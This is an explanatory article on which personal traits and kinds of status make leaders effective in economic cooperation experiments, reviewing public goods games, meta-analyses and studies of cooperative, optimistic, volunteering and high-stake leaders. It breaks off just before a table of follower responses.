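# Which personal traits and status make leaders effective in cooperation experiments

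## How do experiments tell whether a leader is effective?

Leading by example means influencing others only through one's own visible conduct. A worker who stays late to finish a shared task leads by example, as does a country that cuts its emissions before its neighbours have agreed to cut theirs. Eichenseer (2019), in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas*, writes that one hope behind the Paris Agreement on climate change is that one country's effort will set a benchmark and other countries will respond by increasing theirs.

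Economists study leaders' influence in cooperation experiments. One participant, the leader, contributes to a shared project. The followers see that contribution before choosing their own. The leader usually cannot command, reward or punish anyone, so any influence must come from the contribution itself or from what the followers know about the leader.

Some leaders get much more out of their groups than others do. The difference may come from personal traits, such as a willingness to cooperate or optimism about how followers will react, or from status, meaning a rank that the group's members recognise. A generous leader may set a better example, while a respected leader may set an ordinary example that more people copy. Either way, the group ends up with more in the shared project, so an observer cannot tell from the final total alone which of these happened.

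### The public goods game

Economists call a good public if everyone can benefit from it at once and nobody can stop anyone else from using it. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020) defines a public goods game as one in which players can contribute to such a good, and each contribution costs the giver more than it returns to them but less than it returns to all players combined.

A version with two players is enough to show the conflict. Each player starts with 5 tokens. A token that a player keeps pays that player £1.50. A token that a player contributes pays £1 to both players. Contributing one token therefore costs the giver £0.50, because the giver forgoes £1.50 and gets £1 back, while the other player gains £1. If one player contributes *c* tokens and the other contributes *d*, the first player earns

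1.50 × (5 − *c*) + *c* + *d* = 7.50 − 0.50*c* + *d* pounds.

| First player contributes | Second player contributes | First player earns | Second player earns | Pair earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £7.50 | £7.50 | £15.00 |
| 5 | 0 | £5.00 | £12.50 | £17.50 |
| 5 | 3 | £8.00 | £11.00 | £19.00 |
| 5 | 5 | £10.00 | £10.00 | £20.00 |

Each player makes more money by keeping every token, whatever the other player does. But if both do this, they earn £7.50 each instead of the £10 each they could have earned.

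Real participants contribute more than this reasoning predicts. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* describes two older results. Marwell and Ames found in 1981 that most people do not free-ride as the theory predicts, although economics graduate students come much closer to doing so. Andreoni found in 1995 that 75% of participants cooperated on average, and attributed about half of that cooperation to kindness and the other half to confusion about the payoffs. Because of this confusion, a contribution level is hard to trust on its own. Comparisons between groups playing under the same rules are safer, since misunderstanding should be about equally common in all of them.

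Most laboratory games have three or more players and use a more general form of the payoff. With *N* players, a kept token is worth 1 to its owner and a contributed token is worth *q* to every player, where *q* is between 1/*N* and 1. Economists call *q* the marginal per capita return. In the two-player game above, it is £1 divided by £1.50, or two thirds. Experiments commonly use four players and a *q* of 0.4.

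### What changes when one player moves first

In the version with a leader, one of the two players chooses first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before deciding. The payoff rule stays the same. A follower who cares only about money will still keep everything, and a leader who foresees this will too, so the new order of moves doesn't change what purely selfish players do.

Suppose instead that each extra token from the leader draws *r* extra tokens from the follower. The leader's extra token costs the leader £0.50 and brings in *r* pounds, so a selfish leader gains from contributing only if *r* is greater than one half. In the third row of the table, for example, the leader gives 5 tokens and the follower responds with 3. The leader earns £8, which is more than the £7.50 from mutual free-riding but much less than the follower's £11.

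In larger groups the leader gets a return from every follower, so the break-even response per follower is (1 − *q*) / (*q*(*N* − 1)). For four players and a *q* of 0.4, this is again one half.

A high first contribution may come from a leader who likes to cooperate, or from one who cares only about money and expects the follower to contribute in return.

### Followers who cooperate if others do

A leader relies on conditional cooperation, which means that people contribute more when others do. According to *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr classified about 30% of their participants in 2001 as pure free-riders. The rest were willing to contribute something, mostly on condition that others did too.

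To measure how followers respond to a leader, experimenters often use the strategy method. Before learning what the leader has contributed, the follower fills in a table with one response for every contribution the leader could make. In the two-player game, the table has six entries, one for each leader contribution from 0 to 5 tokens. The leader's actual contribution determines which entry counts for payment, so a careless answer can cost the follower money. The table also shows the experimenter how the follower would have responded to contributions the leader never made. Gächter and co-authors later used such tables to sort the leaders themselves into types.

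Why should a visible contribution change anyone's mind? Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, offer a small model with all-or-nothing contributions. Its players dislike unequal earnings: α measures how much a player minds earning less than others, and β how much a player minds earning more. Free-riders, a share *x* of the population, have a β of zero. Everyone else contributes so long as they expect few enough free-riders around them. When all players choose at once, the largest share of free-riders that these conditional cooperators will put up with is

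(*q* + β − 1) / (α + β).

Once a leader has visibly contributed, the other members have one fewer person's contribution to worry about, and this threshold rises by a factor of (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 2). It doubles in a group of three and grows by half in a group of four. A leader who visibly gives nothing harms cooperation by lowering the threshold below its starting point.

Where the model has conditional cooperators do whatever the leader did, the leader contributes if *x* is smaller than (*q**N* − 1) / (α + *q*(*N* − 1)). The choice depends on how many followers the leader expects to bring along and how much the leader would mind being let down by the others. The leader's own β does not appear in the expression, so a leader with no qualms about exploiting people could make the same choice as a kind one.

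### Three measures of effectiveness

Researchers use the word "effective" for different quantities. One is the leader's own contribution. Another is the strength of the followers' response, also called the imitation rate: how often, or how closely, followers match what the leader gave. A third is the group total, which decides how much money the group makes. A simple identity ties them together:

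group total = leader's contribution + followers' response to that contribution.

If the leader in the two-player game contributes *L* and the follower gives *a* + *bL*, the total is *a* + (1 + *b*)*L*. Here *a* is what the follower gives when the leader contributes nothing, and *b* is the extra amount the follower gives for each token from the leader.

Suppose *a* averages 0.5 and *b* averages 0.7 over many pairs. If the leader gives 3 tokens, the follower gives 2.6, for a total of 5.6. A more cooperative or more optimistic leader might give 4, which would raise the total to 7.3 without any change in the follower's schedule. If the leader still gives 3 but the follower looks up to the leader and so responds more strongly, with a *b* of 0.9, the total is 6.2.

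A trait that followers cannot see can work only through *L*. In an anonymous experiment, followers see only how much the leader gave, so they cannot tell an optimist's 4 tokens from anyone else's. Visible status can work through both terms, because followers may copy an esteemed leader more closely, and a leader who knows about the esteem may also give more. To isolate the effect on imitation, researchers have to compare how followers respond to the same contribution from leaders of different status, which the strategy method allows them to do.

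Close imitation doesn't guarantee a good result either, because followers who match a leader closely also match low contributions. If a leader gives only 1 token, a follower who matches exactly brings the total to 2, while the looser follower with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.7 brings it to 2.2.

Experiments give clearer evidence about the effects of status than about the effects of traits. An experimenter can choose the leader at random and assign status in the laboratory, so a difference between treatments has a clear cause. Experimenters can't assign a cooperative character, so they measure participants' traits and compare the groups they lead. Another quality that tends to accompany the measured trait may therefore cause any difference between the groups. Letting people volunteer to lead makes the cause even harder to identify, because volunteers already differ from other participants. For this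 reason, Eisenkopf and Kölpin analyzed only experiments that had a treatment with a randomly chosen leader.

### How much a leader adds on average

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show what an ordinary leader achieves. This is the baseline for judging which leaders do best.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin obtained the individual decisions from 14 studies. On average, members of groups with a leader contributed 50.7% of their tokens, compared with 37.9% in groups without one. Only 11 of the studies, covering 369 groups, tested groups both with and without a leader. In those 11, having a leader raised contributions by an estimated 12.7 percentage points, or 11 points after adjusting for features such as group size and the return on a contribution, which is roughly a third more than leaderless groups give.

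Followers only loosely match their leaders' contributions. Leaders in the 14 studies gave 59.6% of their tokens and followers gave 47.8%, about four fifths as much. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) finds nearly the same ratio, 79%, and a significant overall gain from leadership. Leaders were less effective when the role rotated and more effective when the game added rewards or punishments.

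A leader deciding whether to give one more token should look at the slope, *b* in the notation above, rather than the four-fifths ratio, because followers contribute a little even when the leader gives nothing. Eisenkopf and Kölpin put the slope at 0.68 to 0.71. This is above the break-even value of one half, so in the common designs even a selfish leader would on average gain by giving more. The slope may somewhat overstate the leader's influence, because it comes from repeated play, in which leaders also react to their followers, and in a group that happens to get on well both will contribute a lot.

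Even so, leaders do not profit from leading. In a four-player game with 20 tokens each and a *q* of 0.4, the average contributions would earn the leader the equivalent of 24.3 tokens, each follower 26.7, and each member of a leaderless group 24.5. This fits Eichenseer's finding that leaders benefit less than followers but usually end up no worse off than the average player in a game without a leader.

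Results vary widely around these averages. In four of the comparisons that Eisenkopf and Kölpin list, groups with a leader gave less than groups without one. For example, Gürerk and colleagues recorded contributions of 48.8% with a leader and 56.3% without, and Rivas and Sutter recorded 35% with a leader and 40% without. Both studies had only 12 to 14 groups per treatment, and groups within a treatment differed so much that chance could easily produce gaps of this size. At the other end of the range, Moxnes and van der Heijden found that contributions rose from 13.7% without a leader to 36.6% with one.

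Eisenkopf and his co-authors ran 164 of the 369 groups in the pool, and most of their experiments show large gains. In the other eight studies, counted equally, the average difference is about 6 points, half the headline figure. Leaving out any one study changes only secondary results, but removing a whole family of similar experiments is a stricter test, and a cautious reader might put the typical gain between 6 and 13 points. Ten of the 14 studies took place in German laboratories, which further narrows the evidence.

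Nobody has fully explained why leadership works in some experiments but not others. Sohn and Jang (2024), in *On the effectiveness of leading by example in public goods games*, show in a theoretical model that a leader should help when the return on contributions is high and hurt when it is low. The return cannot explain all of the variation, since leadership has both succeeded and failed in four-player experiments with the same return of 0.4. Cartwright and Lovett (2013) tested returns of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and found no strong evidence that the return changes the extent of conditional cooperation.

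How groups develop over repeated rounds may be part of the answer. Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, found that leaders strongly shape what followers expect and contribute at the start. In later rounds, followers respond more to what other followers have done than to the leader's current contribution, and the leader can do little to repair a bad start. In their experiment, groups with a leader gave 48.2% and groups without one gave 51.2%. If early luck can affect a group's later contributions this much, comparing different kinds of leader requires either many groups or a measure such as the strategy method, which records each follower's response before the group has any history.

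## Do cooperative and optimistic people lead better?

In *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2012) examined which people give most as leaders in an anonymous game and how much their groups gain from it. They focused on cooperativeness, a willingness to contribute when others do, and optimism, a belief that followers will respond to a high contribution with a high one. They found that groups do best under cooperative leaders. Cooperative people are also more optimistic, but this explains only a small part of their success as leaders.

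### Sorting leaders by how they follow

In the experiment, 102 students in Nottingham played the same two-player, five-token game as in the example above. Each student played once, with a stranger, and made decisions for both roles. They chose a single contribution as leader and filled in a strategy-method table as follower. They also predicted how the other player would respond and earned money for accurate predictions.

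Having each student decide as both leader and follower helps to distinguish a wish to cooperate from a hope of getting something back. Followers already know what the leader has given, so their reply doesn't depend on a guess about the other player. Gächter and colleagues could therefore measure each student's cooperativeness from the follower table and compare it with what the same student did as leader.

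Most students fit one of three types, based on their follower tables. Non-cooperators (46%, about 47 people) gave little or nothing whatever the leader did. Weak cooperators (22%, about 22 people) gave more when the leader gave more, but still gave much less than the leader. Strong cooperators (26%, about 27 people) roughly matched the leader's contribution. The remaining 6% fit none of these patterns. The averages for the two cooperative types are based on few people.

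### What each type achieves

Non-cooperators gave about 0.5 tokens on average as leaders, and strong cooperators gave about 2.8. Every student had supplied both a contribution as a leader and a full set of replies as a follower, so the researchers could calculate what any leader and follower would contribute together. The table shows the expected total for each type of leader. The last column converts that total into the pair's earnings, which are £15 plus 50p for every token contributed.

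| Leader's type | Share of students | Expected total, in tokens | Pair earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperator | 46% | 0.92 | £15.46 |
| Weak cooperator | 22% | 2.87 | £16.44 |
| Strong cooperator | 26% | 3.89 | £16.95 |

A strong cooperator gets about four times as much into the project as a non-cooperator. That is still less than four of the ten tokens available, because nearly half of all followers give almost nothing back.

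The order of moves matters even when the two people stay the same. If a strong cooperator leads and a non-cooperator follows, the expected total is 2.85 tokens, but if they swap roles, it falls to 1.17. A strong cooperator who leads gives without waiting for the other player, but one who follows is matching a non-cooperator who has given very little.

Having the more cooperative person go first would raise the pair's total earnings but reduce that person's own. With the average contributions above, a strong cooperator who leads a non-cooperator earns about £6.15, while the follower earns about £10.27. With the roles reversed, the cooperator earns about £7.67 and the non-cooperator £7.92. Going first therefore costs the cooperator around £1.50 and brings the other player more than £2.

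Followers never learned what type of person was leading. They responded only to the number of tokens the leader gave, so their response to 3 tokens was the same whether a strong cooperator or a non-cooperator had given them. Cooperative people led better because they gave more, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were more persuasive.

### Why cooperators expect cooperation

Almost 80% of the strong cooperators predicted that the other player would be one too. Only 26% of players were strong cooperators, so roughly three out of four such predictions would be wrong.

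Psychologists call this pattern the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others resemble them. It gives cooperative people a second reason to lead generously, because they expect a better return than non-cooperators do.

Researchers disagree about whether the label "false" is fair. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011), in *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people who know nothing else about a population should learn something from their own behaviour, because it is one observation of that population. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every possible share of cooperators is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, they should expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if they cooperate themselves, and one third if they defect. Either way, they reason correctly from what they know. Blanco and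 colleagues also cite an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in which people drew on their own choices in this way but did not give them too much weight once they had representative information about others.

The 80% figure is the share of strong cooperators who predicted a partner like themselves, not the probability each of them gave to having such a partner. By the same reasoning, someone who initially considers three types equally common and then counts themselves as one observation should put a probability of one half on their own type and one quarter on each of the others. Their own type is then the best single guess, so everyone in a perfectly sensible group could predict a partner like themselves. Acting on that prediction can still lead them to give too much.

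### Separating optimism from cooperativeness

If cooperators are also optimists, a simple comparison of types cannot show which quality makes them give more. Gächter and colleagues dealt with this statistically, by comparing leaders of different types while holding their predictions about followers constant. The gap between two types then splits into two parts:

gap in leader contributions = γ + δ × (difference in predicted replies).

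Here δ is the number of extra tokens that leaders give for each unit of extra optimism, and γ is the difference in giving between a cooperator and a non-cooperator who expect the same replies. Strong cooperators gave about 2.3 tokens more than non-cooperators. Optimism accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap, or around 0.6 of a token, and cooperativeness for the remaining 1.7 or so. In the abstract of the 2009 working-paper version, the researchers conclude that the differences between leaders largely reflect "social motivations".

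That result is not obvious, because several standard theories of fairness predict that people who cooperate as followers will, with the same expectations, give less as leaders. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, a dislike of earning more than others makes people cooperate as followers but doesn't affect what they give as leaders, while a dislike of earning less than others makes leaders give less. If the two dislikes tend to go together, good followers should give less when they lead.

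Blanco and colleagues list theories that fit the observed pattern better. In one, people care about both the total everyone earns and whoever earns least. Such people will lead generously but, when following, won't reward a partner who has kept everything. In another, some people follow a moral rule that would work well if everybody obeyed it, and feel bad when they break it. In a third, people are kind in general, and kinder to those who seem kind themselves. The Nottingham results do not distinguish among these motives.

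The estimate of a quarter could be too high or too low. Stated predictions are a noisy measure of what people expect, and such noise normally makes beliefs look less important than they are. But a follower table with six entries measures a person's wish to cooperate only coarsely, so if the most eager cooperators are also the most optimistic, some of their eagerness will show up as an effect of beliefs. Each student also filled in both roles in one sitting, so a desire to appear consistent may have linked the two decisions.

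### What mistaken optimism costs the leader and gains the group

Judging roughly from the totals above, the average follower gave about 1.1 tokens when a strong cooperator gave 2.8, and about 0.4 when a non-cooperator gave 0.5. Between these two points, each extra token from the leader raised the average follower's contribution by only about 0.3 of a token. This is below the break-even response of one half, so a leader who knew how followers would actually respond and cared only about money would have kept everything.

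Strong cooperators therefore lost money by leading as they did. They earned about £7.20 on average, less than the £7.50 they would have had if neither player had contributed. Non-cooperators earned about £7.70 as leaders. Followers did better under strong cooperators, earning about £9.75, compared with £7.80 under non-cooperators.

Only part of this loss comes from optimism. If optimism adds 0.6 of a token to a strong cooperator's contribution, it costs the leader about 12p and earns the follower about 50p, leaving the pair about 37p better off. When all members of a group tend to give too little, a leader who errs towards generosity helps the group. Part of the difference in beliefs may also arise because non-cooperators are too pessimistic, so cooperators' mistakes may not account for the whole 12p.

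If followers responded more strongly, as they did in the repeated games that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled, an optimistic leader would make money by giving more, and a pessimistic leader would lose some by holding back.

### Telling leaders the truth about followers

A more direct way to separate cooperativeness from optimism is to change what leaders believe. In *Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014) did this by telling some leaders how followers had behaved. Their 2011 manuscript gives the details.

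At Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, 160 students played a simpler, all-or-nothing game. If the leader defected, both players earned 10 points. If the leader cooperated, the follower could either cooperate, which earned them 14 points each, or defect, which earned the leader 7 and the follower 17. A leader who wants as much money as possible should cooperate if at least three followers in seven, or 43%, will cooperate in return. Each student decided first as a follower and then as a leader, in sessions of ten.

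One group of students made decisions as both leader and follower. Students in a second group did the same, but before deciding as leader, they guessed how many of the nine others in the room had cooperated as followers, and earned money for accuracy. The experimenters told a third group the correct number. Leaders in that group no longer had to guess from their own inclinations, so optimism could no longer explain why cooperators and defectors led differently.

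| What leaders did before choosing | Cooperative followers who also cooperated as leaders | Defecting followers who cooperated as leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Guessed how many would cooperate | 27 of 32 (84%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Learned the true number | 23 of 33 (70%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |

In every row, people who cooperated as followers were more likely to cooperate as leaders, so Gächter and his co-authors' main finding also holds in a different game at a different university. Blanco and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that found almost the same correlation. They also cite Altmann, Dohmen and Wibral (2008), who found a similar result in a trust game, where one player sends money hoping the other will return some.

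The guesses show a strong consensus effect. Students who cooperated as leaders had expected 6.2 of the nine others to cooperate as followers, while those who defected had expected 2.7. Someone who knew only their own choice and reasoned as Dawes suggests would expect 6 if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. The match is partly luck, because sorting students by what they did as leaders picks out the more extreme guesses, but it fits the idea that people were making sensible use of very little information. As leaders, 50 of the 60 students made the choice that would maximise their expected earnings given their guess, and slight risk aversion could explain most of the exceptions.

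Leaders' own type still mattered when they knew the true number. Given the same information, a student who had cooperated as a follower was about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as leader than one who had defected. With 60 people, the estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.056). The manuscript also gives a range of three to seven points for this difference, which is hard to reconcile with the raw gap of 29 points in its table. The effect is in the same direction as the Nottingham result, but its size is uncertain.

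The two teams disagree about whether cooperativeness or optimism matters more. Gächter and his co-authors attribute about a quarter of the gap to beliefs, whereas Blanco and colleagues conclude that the link runs mainly through beliefs and only partly through preferences. Differences between the games may explain much of this disagreement. At Royal Holloway, 54% of followers cooperated, not far above the 43% needed to make cooperating profitable for a leader, so a modest change in expectations could reverse a leader's decision. In Nottingham, leaders could give any number of tokens and lost money on average by giving, so hope of a return can explain less of what they gave.

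The most practical lesson may be that good news about followers seems able to turn some selfish people into good leaders, provided the news is true and cooperation pays. The last column of the table covers students who exploited a generous leader when they had the chance. Of these, 6% cooperated as leaders without any prompting, and 41% did so after learning the true number. The groups are small, and just asking for a guess raised the figure to 21%, so the information may not explain the whole increase. In the Nottingham game, accurate information should have made a selfish leader less likely to cooperate.

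In pilot sessions for the Royal Holloway experiment, telling leaders the true number of cooperators had no significant effect on what they did. The experimenters then added a spoken explanation, with examples, of why the number mattered. Even then, leaders responded less than half as strongly to one more cooperator in the true count as other leaders did to one more in their own guess. One reason, Blanco and colleagues suggest, is that a stated guess partly reflects how strongly a person wants to cooperate. If that also holds for the predictions in Nottingham, optimism alone explains less than a quarter of the gap.

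Their experiment corrected beliefs but didn't assign them at random, since the true number depended on who was in the room. In a stricter test, summarised by Blanco and her co-authors, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker shifted the amount that the second player in a trust game would pay back. They used this shift to isolate the effect of the first player's expectations. Expectations changed how much first players sent, so optimism itself has an effect and doesn't merely accompany a cooperative character.

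### Leaders who meet their followers again

A one-round game can't show how leaders react when followers disappoint them. *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner 2014, the working-paper version of their 2018 article) followed 24 groups of four students in Erfurt, Germany, for ten rounds. Half the groups had a leader, whom the experimenters picked at random so that personal qualities would not affect the comparison. In every round, the experimenters paid leaders for estimating what followers would give, and followers for estimating what the other followers would give.

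The leader's example changed what followers expected of one another. When a leader gave one more token, each follower's estimate of what the other followers would give rose by 0.37 of a token. The estimate rose by 0.52 when the other followers had given one more token in the previous round. Followers acted on their expectations just as members of leaderless groups with the same expectations did, so the leader had no visible effect on how willing they were to cooperate at a given level of trust. Gächter and Renner therefore call leaders "belief managers" in the title of their 2018 article.

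Their estimates also indicate why patience matters. Followers gave about 0.92 of a token for each token they expected from the others. One more token from the leader therefore draws about 0.34 of a token from each follower in the first round, less than the 0.5 the leader needs to break even. But followers see that the others have given more, so they expect more next time. If the leader keeps giving the extra token, the response grows to about 0.54 in the second round and 0.64 in the third, and levels off near 0.78. These figures assume that the correlations reflect cause and effect, and they come from only 12 groups with a leader. If they are right, a leader who gives up after one round takes a loss and misses most of the later gains.

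Leaders in Erfurt did tend to lower their contributions as the rounds went by, and followers gave on average 1.63 tokens (out of 20) less than the leader. Gächter and Renner call this the "leader's curse" and advise leaders to be thick-skinned and to resist giving in when followers fall short. Leaders contributed about as much as they expected their followers to contribute, and somewhat more than that towards the end. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in a working-paper version of their meta-analysis, cite a study by Teyssier (2012) with the same result and describe leaders as almost perfect conditional cooperators.

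This complicates the case for cooperative leaders. A strong cooperator contributes a lot at the start, when an example has the greatest effect, but is used to matching what others do and may cut back once followers disappoint them. Someone less sensitive to being let down might start lower and hold steady. Neither experiment shows who would do better over ten rounds, because Gächter and Renner did not sort their leaders by type and the Nottingham students played only once. Eichenseer concludes from his meta-analysis that only a small proportion of group members are willing to bear the burden of leading, so even a group of conditional cooperators may contain few who will keep leading.

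The Erfurt results are weaker evidence about optimism than they may seem, because leaders stated what they expected followers to give in that round. A leader about to give 15 tokens has reason to expect more than one about to give 5, even if both hold the same view of human nature. The correlation between what leaders expected and what they gave therefore does not show that optimism made them generous. The Nottingham design avoids this problem because students predicted the other player's reply to every contribution a leader might make.

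### When followers can tell who is willing to lead

Outside the laboratory, followers usually know something about their leader, partly from how that person came to lead. In *Leadership and cooperation in a sequential prisoner's dilemma*, Feess, Lippert and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting one player decide who moves first helps, and whether the other player should know that this was a choice.

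They say a follower might cooperate to return the leader's cooperation or to reward the leader for accepting the risk of going first, and they call the second reason selection reciprocity. In their model, only people strongly inclined to return cooperation volunteer to lead, which should select suitable leaders. But if the process is open, a player who knows the other pushed them into going first can infer that the other is probably not very cooperative, and may defect.

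The danger did not materialise. Players whose partner made them go first cooperated as much as first movers in the other treatments, and followers rewarded those who had volunteered. Full openness worked best. Followers thus responded to more than the leader's cooperation, which they could not do in the anonymous Nottingham game. They rewarded a costly act, not a known character, but the result suggests that a cooperative person who visibly chooses to lead can both set a better example and get a warmer response to it.

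## Do gender, risk tolerance, ability and other traits matter?

Gächter and his co-authors also checked whether anything besides cooperativeness and optimism predicted what the Nottingham students gave as leaders. Out of a possible five tokens, economics students gave about 0.8 less than the others. Leaders also gave less if they scored high on a Machiavellianism scale, a questionnaire about how readily a person would manipulate others for personal gain. Gender and willingness to take risks had no clear effect.

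The result for economics students fits Marwell and Ames's older finding that economics graduate students come closer to free-riding than most people. It doesn't show whether studying economics makes people less generous or less generous people choose economics. If followers give about 0.3 of a token for each token from the leader, as they did in Nottingham, a leader who gives 0.8 of a token less costs the pair about 50p. Because the game was anonymous, none of these traits could affect how closely followers copied the leader.

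### Who offers to lead

Traits might also affect who volunteers to lead, which can't be observed when the experimenter appoints every leader. In *Endogenous Leadership Selection and Influence*, Arbak and Villeval (2006) let 141 students in Lyon choose whether to lead. They played in groups of three that changed every round. Each player had 20 units, and each unit contributed paid half a unit to every member. Anyone could offer to contribute first, and if several did, a random draw picked one of them. In a separate treatment, the computer appointed a leader at random.

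About a quarter of players offered to lead in a typical round, even though leading paid badly. In the main treatment, leaders earned 19.5 units on average and their followers earned 25.8. Members of groups in which nobody volunteered earned 20.8, so leaders would have earned slightly more in a group without a leader.

At the start of the session, students could donate part of a €6 fee to charity. Those who later volunteered to lead had given about €1.31 on average, compared with €1.00 for those who did not. Men volunteered slightly more often than women, 26% of the time against 23%. In Arbak and Villeval's regression, the gender gap is 10 percentage points among students who donated nothing but only about half as large at the average donation, because more generous women were more likely to volunteer, while donations made almost no difference for men. Of the five broad personality dimensions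 that psychologists commonly measure, only openness to experience was linked to volunteering, and only weakly.

Most of these characteristics, including gender and donations, had no clear effect on how much people gave once they were leading. Volunteers contributed more than appointed leaders (11.8 units compared with 9.7), partly because appointed leaders were drawn at random and some were free-riders. Among appointed leaders, 24% gave nothing, compared with 8% of volunteers.

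Followers did not copy volunteers more closely than they copied appointed leaders. They gave 47% as much as a volunteer and 52% as much as an appointed leader, and the difference in what followers gave was not significant once Arbak and Villeval controlled for the leader's contribution. But this comparison is biased against volunteers, because when generous people come forward to lead, the people left to follow are less generous than average. A volunteer could be more persuasive than an appointed leader and still get no larger contributions from the group. This may be why Feess and colleagues, in a different game, did find that followers reward volunteers.

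In one treatment, players could see each other's gender and whether each had donated more than average. Followers responded to how much the leader gave, and the leader's gender and donation status made no further difference. This tests whether people imitate leaders with certain visible traits more directly than anything in the Nottingham data, although people might notice other things about a leader besides gender and a small donation.

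Groups that rely on a volunteer to lead can contribute less than groups whose leader is appointed at random. Groups with a volunteer contributed 22.9 units in total, compared with 19.7 for groups with an appointed leader. But nobody volunteered in 44% of cases, and those groups contributed only 5.5 units, which brought the average under the volunteer system down to about 15.3. The comparison is rough because contributions fell over time and the appointed leaders played only in the middle third of some sessions.

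The volunteers had different motives. Arbak and Villeval sorted the students by how often they offered to lead and what they gave in each role. The most frequent volunteers, 18% of the students, gave 16.9 units as leaders and 8.5 as followers, which suggests they cared about the group. Another 27% gave little in either role. Five students gave 18.5 units when leading and only 1.5 when following, as if they hoped to profit from other people's willingness to reciprocate.

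Volunteers who lost the draw for leader could revise their contributions. If the chosen leader gave more than these volunteers had offered, women raised their contribution by an average of 2.7 units, while men cut theirs by about 0.4. Arbak and Villeval suggest that some men valued being leader in itself, and that women cared more about the group's result.

At the University of Montpellier, experimenters first sorted 40 students by their follower tables. The students then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, in which whoever contributed first became the leader. Conditional cooperators led in 32% of rounds and free-riders in 16%. This is slightly puzzling, since people who like to match others have good reason to wait and see what others do. When free-riders did lead, they gave about as much as conditional cooperators. In a fixed group, a selfish leader can hope that giving generously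 early will lead others to cooperate, and benefit from that later. Arbak and Villeval cite an experiment by Gächter and Renner in which free-riders also gave more once they became leaders, because they expected followers to reciprocate.

### Seeing the chance to lead

In *Taking the initiative*, Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010) used a game in which the leader has to work out what a good example would be, whereas in a public goods game everyone can see it. In Konstanz, 96 students played 30 rounds in groups of eight. Each round, the computer paired them off and each player picked a number from 2 to 100. The player with the lower number earned that many points and the other earned nothing. If they picked the same number, each earned half that many points.

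Players tried to undercut one another, so both the numbers and their earnings fell. Eventually someone would jump to a very high number, often 100. The whole group saw it on the results screen, and many players followed. Bruttel and Fischbacher counted 39 students as leaders, including 16 who were the first in their group to try.

These 16 early leaders earned 524 points on average, later leaders 576, and everyone else 643. Leaders predicted their group's response accurately, if anything underestimating it slightly. The cooperative leaders in Nottingham, by contrast, were too optimistic, perhaps because they played only once and hadn't seen how others behaved.

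Early leaders cared more than others about people's total earnings. Before the main game, each student made three choices in which they could give up a token to raise the other person's payment, which left them with less than that person. On average, early leaders gave up the token in almost two of the three choices, and other students in less than one. Leaders also seemed to like attention. Players could pay 10 points to show their seat number next to their choice. Leaders did so in about 16% of the rounds they led, while non-leaders did so less than 1% of the time. When leaders showed their seat number, 66% of the others chose a higher number than before, compared with 48% when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

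Ability may matter too. Leaders did somewhat better on the cognitive reflection test, three short problems whose intuitive answers are wrong (*p* = 0.08). Men made up 75% of early leaders but only 37% of non-leaders. Gender was no longer significant in a regression that included the test score, and Bruttel and Fischbacher conclude that differences in reflection explain the gender gap. The evidence for this is weak. Among men alone, leaders did not score significantly higher than non-leaders, and gender may still have an effect that a sample of 96 is too small to detect.

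Early leaders and non-leaders had similar tolerance for risk. When choosing between lotteries, early leaders picked the safer one 5.3 times on average and non-leaders 5.5 times. Bruttel and Fischbacher suggest that lotteries don't measure the risk in leading, which depends on how well a person can predict other people. This could also explain why risk tolerance showed no effect in Nottingham.

### Giving extra, willingly or because others expect it

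A leader may give generously because they want to help or because they feel leaders ought to. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox (2022) tried to tell these motives apart in *Altruistic or Expected Leadership?*, with 394 first movers in the United States and Mexico. Each split some money between themselves and a charity for children in East Africa. They decided how much to donate if a second person would see their donation before giving, and how much if that person would see it only afterwards. First movers gained no money from what the second person gave, so hope of profit couldn't explain a larger donation in the first case.

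Most participants (70%) gave the same amount whether or not they could influence the other person. Another 22% gave more when they could, and 8% gave less. Participants then chose which of the two cases would have a two-thirds chance of taking effect. Of the 88 people who had given more when they had influence, 58% favoured the case in which they had none and would give less. Many seem to have felt obliged to set an example and welcomed the chance to avoid it.

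However, a person who cares only about the charity might choose the same way if they thought the second person would give more without seeing their donation first. First movers who believed this were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to give extra and then avoid having influence. Among those who gave the same amount in both cases, 71% of the more generous half chose to go where they could influence someone, compared with 52% of the less generous half. Fernández-Duque and Hiscox conclude that altruism is the main motive. Expectations also seem to play some part, because people gave a larger extra amount if they thought others expected a lot from someone in their position.

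### Leaders who gain more or have more to give

Some differences between leaders come from their position, such as how large a stake they have in a shared project. *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity* (Yu and Kocher, 2020) tested whether a member with a larger stake should go first. Its 236 participants in Munich played ten rounds in groups of four. Every contributed token paid 0.8 to each of two members and 0.4 to each of the other two, so a high-stake member lost 0.2 by giving a token and a low-stake member lost 0.6.

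Appointed leaders with a high stake gave about twice as much as those with a low stake. When members could choose whether to lead, those with a high stake volunteered 39.4% of the time, compared with 22.7% for those with a low stake. But groups with high-stake leaders did not contribute significantly more, averaging 9.2 tokens out of 20 compared with 8.2 under low-stake leaders.

The followers' responses help explain why. The table shows how many extra tokens followers gave for each extra token from an appointed leader, using Yu and Kocher's estimates. The last column is the total response at which the leader breaks even, which is 0.2 / 0.8 for a high-stake leader and 0.6 / 0.4 for a low-stake one.

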